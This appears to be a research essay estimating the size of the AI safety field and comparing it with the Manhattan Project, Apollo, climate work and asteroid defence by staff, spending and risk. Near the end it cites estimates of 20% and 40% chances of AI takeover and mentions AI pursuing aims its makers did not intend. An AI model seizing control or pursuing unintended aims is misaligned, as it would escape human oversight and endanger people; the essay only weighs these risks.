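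To check for errors, Silva ran a sample through a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in the study and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of its main aims. Some of the agreement on aims would be expected by chance, because both models answered yes for most papers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on that question. A human reader who reviewed the disagreements sided with the original labels in 96 of 131 cases.

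Mistakes at this rate could change a year's total by a fair amount, but they could hardly account for a rise from 34 papers to 1,282. The two counts also give similar shares in each year they both cover. This agreement would be more reassuring if the counts had used models from different developers, since two DeepSeek models may make the same mistakes.

The definition of safety matters more than the errors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. When Silva compared the two sets of labels, the ethics labels agreed closely, but *Mind the Gap!* used a wider safety class that included robustness and explainability. A narrow definition may also exaggerate growth. There were few highly capable systems in 2019, so some people may have started to write "safety papers" because the systems they study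 became more capable, without changing their interests much.

From 2022 to 2025 the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744, while McAleese's count of technical researchers roughly doubled. People from outside the safety organisations seem to have written most of the additional papers. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth, but that still leaves about 800 papers by people whom a count based on a list of safety organisations would probably miss.

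How many FTEs those papers represent depends on how long they took to write. If each took one person-year of work in total, they add up to 800 FTEs, more than McAleese's technical count for 2025. At half a person-year each, they add up to 400. Both durations are guesses. Some of the papers would also fail McAleese's test, because their authors weren't trying to reduce existential risk. Still, the papers make it hard to believe that only 600 FTEs did technical safety research in 2025.

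Papers are a poor measure of some kinds of safety work. Evaluations account for 100 of McAleese's technical FTEs, but Silva found only 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in six years. Much of the field's work is published as reports, blog posts and preprints, which neither count includes. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers Silva found.

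### A range for 2026

Nobody seems to have published a full headcount for 2026, but the number of people entering the field suggests that it is growing quickly. Organisers of research fellowships, which train people for safety work, expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field the year before. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work on AI safety. That rate can't be applied to all fellows, because MATS is unusually selective and some people do more than one fellowship. But if only one in five found a full-time job in the field, that would add 400 to 500 people in a year.

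For late 2025, a reasonable range for technical work is 600 to 1,200 FTEs. The lower end is McAleese's count, and the upper end assumes he missed half of the people, which the conference papers make plausible. For non-technical work, the range is about 400 to 1,000. The lower end is McAleese's count minus three quarters of the staff at four broad organisations (the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the European AI Office), and the upper end is double his count. The total is 1,000 to 2,200 FTEs.

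Another year of growth at 20–30% brings this to between 1,200 and 2,900 in autumn 2026, with a best guess of about 2,000. The upper end is consistent with 80,000 Hours' figure of a "few thousand". The same steps give about 150 to 320 FTEs for interpretability, 120 to 260 for evaluations and 15 to 30 for control. These three ranges are the least reliable because they assume the people McAleese missed do the same mix of work as those he found.

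## How does AGI work compare in size with the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944 and made about 610,000 hires in total. Only a couple of thousand of its workers were at Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, and a few related sites. The leading AI companies have about 20,000 staff, far fewer than the whole project but far more than Los Alamos, so the comparison depends on which figure is used.

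### Peak employment and total hires

All of these numbers ultimately come from a classified history of the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, commissioned the history in late 1944, according to *Manhattan District History* by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used two graphs from the history's volume on personnel. One shows the number of people the project's contractors employed each month, which peaked 22 months after the Army set up the Manhattan District, the unit in charge of the work. Wellerstein read the other as showing that the contractors had hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946 and that more than 560,000 had left.

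Those totals imply that fewer than 50,000 people still worked on the project at the end of 1946. The Manhattan District reported about 38,000 people in operations and research and 3,003 in construction then, so the totals are roughly right.

Peak employment and total hires differ so much because workers kept leaving. Hanford, the site in Washington State that produced plutonium, lost an average of 20% of its construction workers every month. At that rate, a site with 1,000 workers has to hire 200 people a month to stay the same size, and after a year 3,400 people will have worked there. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, monthly turnover was 17% in construction and 6.6% in operations.

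Most of the workers who left Hanford's construction force resigned, with three resignations for every dismissal. Of those who resigned, 26% left because of illness and 14% left for another job. Only 2% complained about wages.

Some of the 610,000 joined after the war, so Wellerstein also estimated how many people it took to make the bombs. He assumed the contractors replaced about 17% of their staff every month, because that rate came closest to reproducing the total number of hires. He then excluded everyone hired after August 1945, which left about 485,000. One reader objected that layoffs after the war must have raised the average, so the wartime rate was probably lower. Wellerstein replied that turnover had varied a lot and that he had chosen a constant rate to fit the total. His estimate is therefore reasonable, but it could be wrong by tens of thousands.

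Both cumulative figures also count hires rather than people, so someone who was hired by two contractors in turn appears twice. This probably happened often. According to the Manhattan District, many construction workers took jobs in operations and maintenance when their work ended, and its offices directed surplus workers from one contractor to another. The number of different people must therefore be lower, but nobody seems to know by how much.

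Official round numbers vary for similar reasons. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives "well over 600,000 people", which is close to the total hires through 1946. Elsewhere the Service gives "over 500,000", which is closer to Wellerstein's wartime estimate.

AI companies report how many people they employ on a given date, so the comparable Manhattan Project figure is 125,310. No company seems to publish how many people it has hired in total.

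### Builders, plant operators and scientists

Most of the people working on the Manhattan Project at its peak in June 1944 were construction workers. The construction force reached about 90,000 in April, which would have been 72% of the June total if all of them were still at work, and then shrank to 46,726 by the end of the year. As the plants opened, the project needed people to run them, and by May 1945 it had 68,928 workers in operations and research, many of them at Oak Ridge.

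"A couple thousand" is too low a count of the Manhattan Project's scientists, although Los Alamos and the related sites barely show on Wellerstein's graph. Research contractors also employed scientists at universities in Chicago, New York and California. The graph covers only contractors' employees, so it leaves out the technical staff who were soldiers. By the time the first bomb fell on Japan, the Manhattan District had picked more than 3,600 scientific and technical men for its own military unit. Adding them to the couple of thousand at Los Alamos gives more than 5,000 people, some of whom were not scientists. Counting civilian researchers at the universities would raise the total further.

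The AI companies probably have between 4,000 and 10,000 researchers, if a fifth to a half of their staff do research. By this measure, about as many people are already building AGI as worked on the scientific side of the Manhattan Project, and perhaps more. Technical safety work had 600 to 1,200 full-time equivalents in late 2025, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of that size.

Counting all staff changes the result. The companies' 20,000 employees are about a sixth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, and the 2,000 or so people who work on safety are less than a sixtieth. But the project's total includes the people who built and operated its plants. The nearest equivalent for AI is the people who build and run data centres and make chips, most of whom work for other companies. A fair comparison would add these workers to the AI total or remove the plant builders and operators from the project's.

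The Manhattan Project figure of 125,310 leaves out many suppliers. One of Wellerstein's readers argued that it should include everyone who supplied, housed and fed the workers, and thought a case could be made for 10% of the American workforce. The reader gave no calculation, and 10% seems much too high for a project that took about 1% of the country's war spending.

America also has many more workers now. Wellerstein put the wartime labour force at 53 to 56 million, so the project employed about 0.2% of it at the peak. The same unrounded share of today's labour force, which is roughly 170 million, would be about 390,000 people. The leading AI companies employ about 0.01%, even if all their staff are counted as American, which many of DeepMind's are not. As a share of the workforce, the companies are about a twentieth the size of the Manhattan Project, compared with a sixth by headcount.

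The Manhattan Project was perhaps 5 to 10 times as large as today's AI safety field by technical staff, and about 60 times as large by all staff at one time. The easiest way to exaggerate the difference is to compare everyone the project ever hired with the people who work on AI safety today, which gives a ratio of about 300.

### Comparing the money

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). In its peak year, the project cost 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produced.

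Stine says Manhattan Project spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP in 1946, but the year must be a mistake. Monthly costs from Hewlett and Anderson's history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, posted by a reader of Wellerstein's article, add up to $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946. If $281 million had been 0.4% of GDP, GDP would have been about $70 billion, less than America had been spending on the war each year. The 1944 figure implies a GDP of about $235 billion, which is much more plausible.

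Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). This was 77% more than the year before. Even if the Manhattan Project cost $50 billion in today's money, the four companies planned to spend more than 14 times as much in a single year.

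Comparing shares of GDP is fairer, because the economy is so much larger now. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) calculated that the same share in 2020 was about $80 billion a year. That implies a GDP of about $20 trillion, of which the planned $725 billion is 3.6%. If GDP has since grown to about $30 trillion, the share is 2.4%. The planned spending is therefore six to nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

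Much of this money isn't for AGI. The companies' data centres also run search engines, store photographs and host other firms' websites, and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. Companies, including OpenAI, also use their AI chips much of the time to answer customers' queries. The companies don't report how much of their capital spending is meant for AGI.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, that share would be $120 billion, or about a sixth of the $725 billion. If more than a sixth of the $725 billion is for AGI, the AGI effort is larger relative to the economy than the Manhattan Project was. This is a cautious test, since the $725 billion leaves out researchers' pay and everything that other companies spend.

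| Measure | Manhattan Project | Building AGI, 2026 | Making AGI safe, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technical staff | more than 5,000 | 4,000–10,000 | 600–1,200 (late 2025) |
| All staff at one time | 125,310 | about 20,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share of the American labour force | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Spending in one year, as a share of American GDP | 0.4% | 2.4–3.6%, much of it not for AGI | 0.003% |

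The last figure for safety assumes a GDP of $30 trillion and spending of $1 billion a year, which 80,000 Hours considers a high estimate.

Building AGI employs fewer people in total than the Manhattan Project did but probably costs more, because AI companies spend far more on chips than on staff. Much of the Manhattan Project's spending in 1944 paid people to pour concrete, lay pipes and watch dials. Safety work is smaller than the Manhattan Project by every measure, but the size of the gap varies between measures.

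### Apollo, the genome and CERN

The Apollo programme is the other project people often mention. NASA usually puts Apollo's workforce at about 400,000, including contractors' employees. In its peak year, 1966, Apollo took 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project. Apollo lasted much longer, so its total cost was $98 billion in 2008 prices, compared with $22 billion for the Manhattan Project.

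Apollo's cost also depends on what is counted. Stine used a NASA figure of $19.4 billion in the prices of the time, while another NASA account gives $25.4 billion, probably because only one of them includes later missions that used Apollo equipment.

Most large scientific projects are much smaller than these two. According to Levin and Maas, the Human Genome Project, which read the full sequence of human DNA, cost the equivalent of $400 million a year for 13 years. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, cost about $475 million a year to build over roughly ten years. Running it costs more than $1 billion a year.

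If safety work receives $1 billion a year, it has about twice the annual budget of the genome project and nearly as much as the collider costs to run each year. That budget looks fairly ordinary compared with those of most of the largest projects in science, though people who want to show that safety is neglected tend to compare it with the Manhattan Project or with spending on AI.

### Would more resources bring AGI sooner?

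People who talk about a "Manhattan Project for AGI" usually care about speed as well as size. They want to know whether a government could get AGI years earlier by spending enough. Levin and Maas argue that this depends on how far the science has advanced. In 1932, the American government could have spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which problems to spend the money on.

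By 1942, scientists had divided the task into parts that different teams could work on at the same time, such as separating the right kind of uranium and shaping the explosives. Levin and Maas call the extent to which a problem can be divided like this its "surface area". More money speeds up work on a problem with a large surface area, but when the surface area is small, progress may depend on a few people having ideas in the right order, and hiring thousands more does little.

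They call the period when a huge effort would work a "runway". At that point, a project with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing ones could finish within several years something that would otherwise take more than a decade. They considered three possibilities for AGI:

- The runway lies ahead, but researchers first need to make more basic discoveries.
- The field is already on the runway, perhaps because making existing systems larger is enough.
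- There is no runway, because a single unexpected discovery will make AGI possible with computers that already exist.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the first was the most likely. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded to give it that much. Levin and Maas reasoned that if the experts had known how to turn money into AGI, investors would have paid for it.

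That evidence now points the other way. Levin and Maas thought a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be too large for private companies, but four companies' planned spending for 2026 was about nine times the $80 billion figure Levin and Maas used. By their reasoning, this should make the second possibility more likely.

A sudden surge in AI investment is weaker evidence that investors expect AGI than it would have been in 2020, when AI systems earned little. Companies can now sell the systems they already have, so a data centre may pay for itself even if AGI is decades away. Investors can also be wrong about the science. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on an early attempt at something like AGI, and Levin and Maas think it misjudged how close the field was.

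Levin and Maas suggest other signs of a runway. Researchers should be able to list the smaller problems that add up to AGI and predict how much progress a given amount of computing power or data will produce. The work should depend more on equipment than on rare insights, and teams should be able to try several approaches at once and learn quickly which ones work. AI research now depends heavily on equipment, which counts in favour of a runway, but there is still no agreed definition of AGI or list of problems whose solution would amount to it.

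### What scientists knew in 1942

The main objection to the analogy is that physicists understood how a bomb would work before the project began, while nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Levin and Maas accept that AGI research in 2020 was less mature than nuclear physics just before the Manhattan Project, but they think this could change.

A commenter on the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* gives a simplified picture of how much the physicists knew. They could work out how long the project would take by dividing the amount of uranium-235 a bomb required by the rate at which they could separate it from ordinary uranium. Early estimates of the amount differed by a factor of ten, so the answer could have been one year or ten. Even so, they knew which numbers they needed, while nobody can write down a similar calculation for AGI.

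The project was hard to predict even though the principles were known, because getting from the physics to a working factory was still a very large step in 1942. Stine notes that the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project cost about 15 times that. The Army also paid for two kinds of bomb fuel, uranium and plutonium, because it was unsure how well either production method would work.

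The success of scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, has weakened the objection. If scaling is enough, developers can build AGI without a theory of intelligence, much as people bred better wheat before they knew about genes. Soon after the release of GPT-3, Levin and Maas supposed that scaling might produce AGI at the level of "GPT-5 or GPT-12". GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, could not do all the tasks in most people's jobs, but models have improved a great deal since GPT-3. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also set a date for part of the plan, aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

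Other researchers still think current methods lack something basic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, spending more on the same methods will produce better products but won't reach AGI. Companies would want better products either way, so their spending doesn't show whether he is right.

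The Manhattan Project also had a single, clear goal and one customer, the government. Stine contrasts it with US government energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. That research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheap fuel and a clean environment, and its results had to sell on the open market. By 2008 it had cost $118 billion in 2008 prices, more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project, and people generally consider it less successful. In these respects, AGI work looks more like energy research, since companies disagree about what would count as success and have to please customers along the way.

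### A Manhattan Project for safety

Some people have proposed a crash programme for safety instead. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* imagines one that begins when leading scientists realise that AGI is months or a few years away and probably dangerous. It would have tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of the best AI scientists and many assistants. The post argues that such a project would be unlikely to succeed if it began with what people knew at the time of writing, because too few leading scientists would agree on what the problem was and there was no clear plan for solving it. According to the post, even 40 highly motivated and well-funded scientists probably couldn't solve it in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide.

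The author concludes that safety researchers should prepare for a larger effort. They can make the danger clear enough that other scientists would want to join, and narrow down the approaches so that a large team would know where to begin. If so, a small group could matter a great deal before a large one would be useful.

The post has no data on how easily safety work can be split among many people, and this probably varies by the kind of work. Several teams can test the same model for different dangers at once, so evaluations could use many more people fairly quickly. It is much less clear what a thousand new people would do to make a system reliably follow its makers' intentions when it is more capable than they are.

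## How does AGI safety compare in size with climate work and asteroid defence?

Climate work and asteroid defence both aim to prevent harm, so it is fairer to compare them with AGI safety than with the companies that build AGI. About 2,000 people work on AGI safety. Climate work is far larger by any sensible measure, and the search for dangerous asteroids is probably smaller. Yet climate work is badly short of resources, while the few people searching for asteroids have already removed most of the risk from the largest ones.

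### Who counts as a climate worker?

The smallest figure for climate work comes from the IPCC (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In August 2025 it appointed 664 experts from 111 countries to write and edit its seventh assessment report, compared with 721 for the sixth. The experts are volunteers, and if each gave a quarter of their working hours, they would add up to 166 full-time equivalents. Counting only these experts would make AGI safety look twelve times the size of climate science.

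The 664 experts assess the thousands of papers that climate scientists publish each year, so they are only a small part of the field. Governments and observer organisations nominated 3,771 people for those places, and there must be many more climate researchers than that, since hardly anyone would nominate a doctoral student.

Nobody seems to publish a worldwide count of climate researchers, so we have to guess what share of them were IPCC nominees. If it was one in ten, there would be about 38,000 climate researchers, and if it was one in fifty, about 190,000. That is roughly 20 to 95 times the size of the AGI safety field. The comparison includes AGI safety policy work because the IPCC also covers the effects of climate change and ways to limit it.

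Job counts are much higher. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewables Jobs See First Slowdown Amid Global Deployment Growth* (2026) reports that 16.6 million people worked in renewable energy in 2024. The International Energy Agency's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025) puts employment in the whole energy sector at 76 million for the same year.

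| Group | People | Compared with 2,000 in AGI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and editors of the next IPCC report | 664 | a third |
| People nominated for those places | 3,771 | 2 times |
| Climate researchers (a guess) | 38,000–190,000 | 20–95 times |
| Jobs in renewable energy, 2024 | 16.6 million | 8,300 times |
| All jobs in energy, 2024 | 76 million | 38,000 times |

The 76 million figure is not a usable count of climate workers because it includes people who mine coal and drill for oil. Coal employment was 8% higher in 2024 than in 2019, so some of the growth in energy jobs was in work that causes climate change.

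When McAleese published his 2025 count of the safety field, one reader compared it with an earlier figure of 16.2 million renewable energy jobs, and with about 690,000 full-time equivalent "green jobs" in Britain alone. Another reader liked the idea of a comparison with climate work but objected that green jobs are not research jobs.

The objection is right. Electricians, pipefitters, plant operators and similar technical workers make up more than half of the world's energy workforce, according to the IEA. An electrician who connects a solar farm helps limit climate change by installing something that already works. Most people in AGI safety are trying to find out what would work, or to persuade governments and companies to act, so their counterparts in climate work are the researchers, policy specialists and campaigners.

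Climate work and AGI safety are also at different stages. Engineers know how to make electricity without burning coal, and much of the remaining task is to build enough equipment, which takes millions of people. If somebody discovered a reliable way to keep AGI safe, applying it might take a large workforce, or very few people if it only required a handful of companies to change how they train their models. So we can't infer how many people should work on AGI safety from the number who install solar panels.

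The 80,000 Hours career guide's figure of "millions" of people working on climate change is correct only if it includes those who make and install equipment. If we count only researchers, AGI safety is still a much smaller field than climate change, but by a factor of tens rather than thousands.

The number of jobs has become a less reliable measure even of installation work. Renewable energy installations reached a record in 2024, but jobs grew by only 2.3%, and IRENA names automation as one of the pressures on the workforce. As at the AI companies, the amount of work done can grow much faster than the number of people doing it.

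### How much money goes to each?

The research organisation Climate Policy Initiative (2026) found that global climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024 and estimated $2.1 trillion for 2025. By this measure climate work is about 2,000 times as large as AI alignment and control, which receive perhaps $1 billion a year.

This comparison has the same fault as the one with green jobs. Most climate finance is investment in things such as power stations and transport, and many of the investors expect a profit. Domestic private investors, including households, provided 60% of the money for limiting climate change. A company that builds a wind farm to sell electricity does reduce emissions, but its budget isn't comparable with the salaries of safety researchers.

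The $2 trillion total is also open to dispute. In a submission to a United Nations committee on climate finance, *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, the Indian government argued that the figure's scope, methods and data needed closer examination.

Climate donations are a better comparison, since donors pay for much of the work on AI safety. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, about 2.1% of all charitable giving in the world. Helen Mountford says in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford* that about $6 billion of this came from foundations. That leaves $5.7 billion to $12.4 billion from individuals, whose giving seems to account for nearly all of the uncertainty.

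Climate donations are therefore about 12 to 18 times the $1 billion spent on AI safety. The gap in donations is probably wider, because the $1 billion presumably includes what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams. But even a factor of 50 would be far smaller than 2,000.

Climate work still has less money than it needs. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* compares several scenarios and puts the minimum investment needed at $6.2 trillion a year, about three times the current $2.1 trillion. Growth in climate finance has slowed from 30% in 2021 to 6% in 2024 and an estimated 2–3% in 2025. At 2.5% a year, it would take about 44 years to reach $6.2 trillion.

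The energy sector is short of people too. More than half of the 700 energy companies, unions and training institutions that the IEA surveyed reported critical difficulties in hiring. The number of newly qualified people entering the sector each year would have to rise by 40% to keep the shortage from getting worse by 2030. In rich countries, 2.4 energy workers are close to retirement for every new worker under 25.

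A shortage of workers doesn't prove that one more electrician would do more good than one more safety researcher. Employers report shortages when they don't want to raise wages, and some of the vacancies are in oil and gas. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that a field with millions of workers has no use for more.

### The McDonald's remark

People often quote David Morrison, a NASA scientist, to show how few people work on a serious risk. He said that on a typical night, more people stood behind the counter of a local McDonald's than searched the world's skies for dangerous asteroids. Astronomy's *Watching over the night* (2004) repeats the remark without a date or source and adds that it was no longer true.

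The article gives no headcount to support the correction. It lists six search programmes with nine telescopes in total. One observer at each would make nine people on a clear night, and a busy McDonald's can easily have that many behind the counter. Two of the telescopes were fully automatic, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). However, the list leaves out smaller programmes in countries such as Italy and Japan. The remark may well have been close to true in 2004, but anyone who quotes it today is repeating a claim that a magazine declared out of date more than 20 years ago.

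The comparison also counts only the people who are at a telescope at one moment, which is unusual. It leaves out people who work other shifts and everyone who calculates orbits or builds telescopes. The same rule applied to AGI safety might count only the people running an experiment at a given moment.

### Who looks for asteroids now?

No current staff total for the asteroid surveys seems to exist. NASA describes four major surveys it funds (Catalina, Pan-STARRS, ATLAS and LINEAR) and groups that follow up discoveries, but doesn't give staff numbers or budgets. The American Scholar's *Asteroid Hunters*, from spring 2025, mentions "dozens" of people around the world who operate telescopes at night. With the scientists and engineers who support them, the total might be a few hundred, but that is a guess.

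The American Scholar's account of one night at the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona shows why asteroid searches need so few people. The observer, David Rankin, would normally have been alone on the mountain, and a colleague was operating the telescope next door from Tucson. Rankin also says in Smithsonian magazine's *From a Remote Observatory, He's Defending Our Planet* that the observers work alone.

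The telescope takes four pictures of the same patch of sky over 20 minutes, and an asteroid moves against the stars from one picture to the next. Software marks the objects that may have moved, and Rankin rejects the ones that are stars or known asteroids. He sends the rest to the Minor Planet Center, an office at Harvard that keeps the world's catalogue of asteroids. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then uses the positions to calculate possible orbits and the chance of an impact.

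That night Rankin found an asteroid about 230 metres across. A neighbouring telescope and others in Chile, Illinois and Kansas also tracked it, and it took another 36 days of observations to work out an approximate orbit. In five years he had found only 25 asteroids large and close enough to count as potentially hazardous, among thousands of smaller ones.

Most of the growth in asteroid defence has come from better equipment. The Minor Planet Center had 59 million observations in its database in December 2008 and has now received more than 400 million. Some survey teams have closed because others did the job better. The National Research Council counted five American programmes in 2005 and three in 2010. LONEOS, which closed in 2008 after about 15 years, had found 288 asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth, while the Catalina survey had found more than 2,400 by 2010. Anyone judging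 the effort by the number of teams would have thought it was shrinking.

Spending is just as hard to pin down. In a short review from about 2013, Open Philanthropy reported that the United States spent about $20 million a year on finding asteroids, and that reaching the government's target by 2030 would take about $50 million a year. Current spending must be well above $20 million. NASA is building an infrared space telescope that should launch in 2027, and the B612 Foundation, a private group, once estimated that its own asteroid-hunting space telescope would cost $450 million. NASA also tested asteroid deflection in 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes.

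### What the searchers have found

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids 1 kilometre or more across. NASA aimed to finish by 2008 and was a little late. It has now found 873 of them, according to The American Scholar. If that is at least 90%, no more than about 97 have yet to be found.

In 2005 Congress gave a second order, to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region but wouldn't threaten humanity. By early 2025 astronomers had found 11,209, or about 45% of the estimated 25,000. They missed the deadline partly for lack of money. According to the National Research Council, the government didn't budget for the new target and Congress didn't approve new funding, so there was little progress in the first five years.

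The percentages depend on an estimate of how many asteroids exist, which astronomers can't observe directly. They also depend on how much light asteroids reflect, because telescopes measure brightness, and a small, pale asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one. Astronomers used to assume that near-Earth asteroids reflect 11% of the sunlight they receive, and later raised this to 14%. Estimated width is inversely proportional to the square root of that figure, so the change reduced the average estimate by about 11%. An asteroid previously estimated at 140 metres wide was now estimated at about 124 metres and no longer belonged in the target group.

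Harris (2003) pointed out in *Re: Sound bites on asteroid searches* that telescope surveys find the largest asteroids fastest, even when that isn't the goal, because they are the easiest to see. The largest asteroids are also the most dangerous, so early surveys removed much more of the risk than later ones can. Harris called this a lucky coincidence. AGI safety has no obvious equivalent, because the failures that are easiest to find in today's models may not be the ones that matter most in future systems.

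### How large is the risk from asteroids?

Open Philanthropy calls asteroid risk "extremely quantifiable". Scientists can estimate how many asteroids of each size exist, how often they hit the Earth and how many remain undiscovered. They can then multiply the chance of each kind of impact by the number of people it would kill to get an expected number of deaths per year. This is a very long-run average, because nobody dies in almost every year, but very rarely an impact could kill a large part of humanity.

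In 2003 NASA estimated that by 2008 the risk from asteroids would be equivalent to about 150 deaths a year. The National Research Council put it at 91 in 2010, and a 2012 presentation put it at 64 and projected a fall to 33 by 2030. The estimates fell because astronomers kept finding asteroids and calculating that they would miss, not because any orbits had changed.

The chance of a global disaster shows the same effect. Morrison (2005) wrote that an impact large enough to ruin harvests and cause mass starvation worldwide happens once or twice per million years on average, or a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 per century. By 2011 astronomers had found about 93% of the asteroids larger than 1 kilometre, and none of those is likely to hit within a century. If the undiscovered 7% are no more dangerous than the others seemed before they were found, the chance of such an impact falls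 to between 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 70,000. Comets would add some risk, since they are harder to find in advance.

### Effort divided by risk

We can judge whether a field is small for its problem by dividing the effort by the size of the risk. In figures from around 2010, spending on asteroid defence was $20 million a year and the risk was 91 expected deaths a year, which is about $220,000 for each expected death.

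We need an estimate of the risk from AGI, but estimates vary a great deal. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* reports that Jonas Vollmer put the chance that AI kills us and creates a world run by AI systems at 20%, while Buck Shlegeris thought an AI takeover was 40% likely. Dahlgren adds that most people in the AI safety community hold more moderate views.

If Vollmer is right, and "us" means all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 1.6 billion. The summary of his view gives no time period, but spread over a century, that would be 16 million deaths a year. If the danger is concentrated in the next few decades, the yearly figure for that period is several times higher. The same calculation with Shlegeris's estimate would need a further assumption about how many people would die, because a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

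| | Spending per year | Expected deaths per year | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding asteroids, about 2010 | $20 million | 91 | $220,000 |
| AGI safety, if the risk is 20% | $1 billion | 16 million | $60 |
| AGI safety, if the risk is 1% | $1 billion | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| AGI safety, if the risk is 0.01% | $1 billion | 8,000 | $125,000 |

The 1% and 0.01% rows are for readers who think Vollmer's estimate is much too high. Even at 0.01%, AGI safety receives less money relative to its risk than the search for asteroids did in 2010. The ratios of funding to risk would be equal if the risk from AGI were about 1 in 18,000 per century.

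Asteroid detection probably looks even better funded today, relative to the risk. If spending has risen tenfold to $200 million (an invented figure) and expected deaths have fallen to 64, the field now receives about $3 million per expected death. The risk from AGI would have to be as low as 1 in 250,000 for the two fields to be equally well funded by this measure.

Counting people leads to the same conclusion. If 200 people search for asteroids, there is about half an expected death per year for each of them. If the risk from AGI is 20%, there are 8,000 expected deaths per year for each of the 2,000 people in AGI safety. AGI safety has ten times as many workers, but thousands of times fewer per expected death.

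The calculation treats all deaths alike, although 80,000 Hours argues that human extinction would be far worse than the death of 99% of people because it would also prevent all future generations. The calculation also gives only the average effort per unit of risk, not how much good the next dollar would do.

Climate change doesn't fit easily into the table, because most of its harm isn't sudden death on a global scale. Another way to compare the fields is by how much of the funding experts say they need they actually receive. In 2010 the search for asteroids received $20 million of the $50 million a year it needed to meet its target, or 40%. Climate work receives $2 trillion of the $6.2 trillion it needs, or about 32%. By this measure climate work is more underfunded than the asteroid search, although it receives 100,000 times as much money. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of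 how much funding AGI safety needs.

The size of the risk is also a large part of why 80,000 Hours ranks AI above climate change. It reads the IPCC's sixth assessment report as evidence that climate change will be hugely destructive, most of all for the world's poorest people, but won't end civilisation. Most of the Earth would stay habitable even in the worst scenarios, with 6°C of warming. 80,000 Hours also considers a pessimistic estimate that climate change cuts the world's output by 30%. If the economy otherwise grows by 2.5% a year, people in 75 years would be about 4.2 times as rich as today instead of six times.

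An average like that can hide a great deal of suffering, since people in a richer world may still starve after a failed harvest. Someone who cares mainly about the poor in this century could accept all of these figures, including the headcounts, and still put climate change first.

### Why the estimate for AGI is less certain

Astronomers can check their predictions against what happens. They have detected 11 small asteroids before they hit the Earth. In 2008 the Catalina survey found one that reached Sudan within 19 hours, as predicted. Predictions also improve with more observations. The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose at first after its discovery, then fell to 0.0017%.

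Deaths from asteroid impacts are harder to estimate than the number of impacts. Open Philanthropy notes that only one impact in recorded history has caused serious damage, and that the effects depend on many details of the asteroid and how it strikes. But the successive estimates of 150, 91 and 64 deaths a year differ by little more than a factor of two, and most of the decline has a known cause.

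No AGI has ever existed, so researchers cannot estimate its risk from past disasters. Nor can they catalogue the threats and calculate their paths, as astronomers do with asteroids. An estimate has to combine judgements about when companies will build AGI, how capable it will become, whether it will pursue aims its makers did not intend, and whether people could stop it. Experts can be badly divided about a single step. According to 80,000 Hours, they give a 40–60% chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and so improve faster and faster, is broadly correct.

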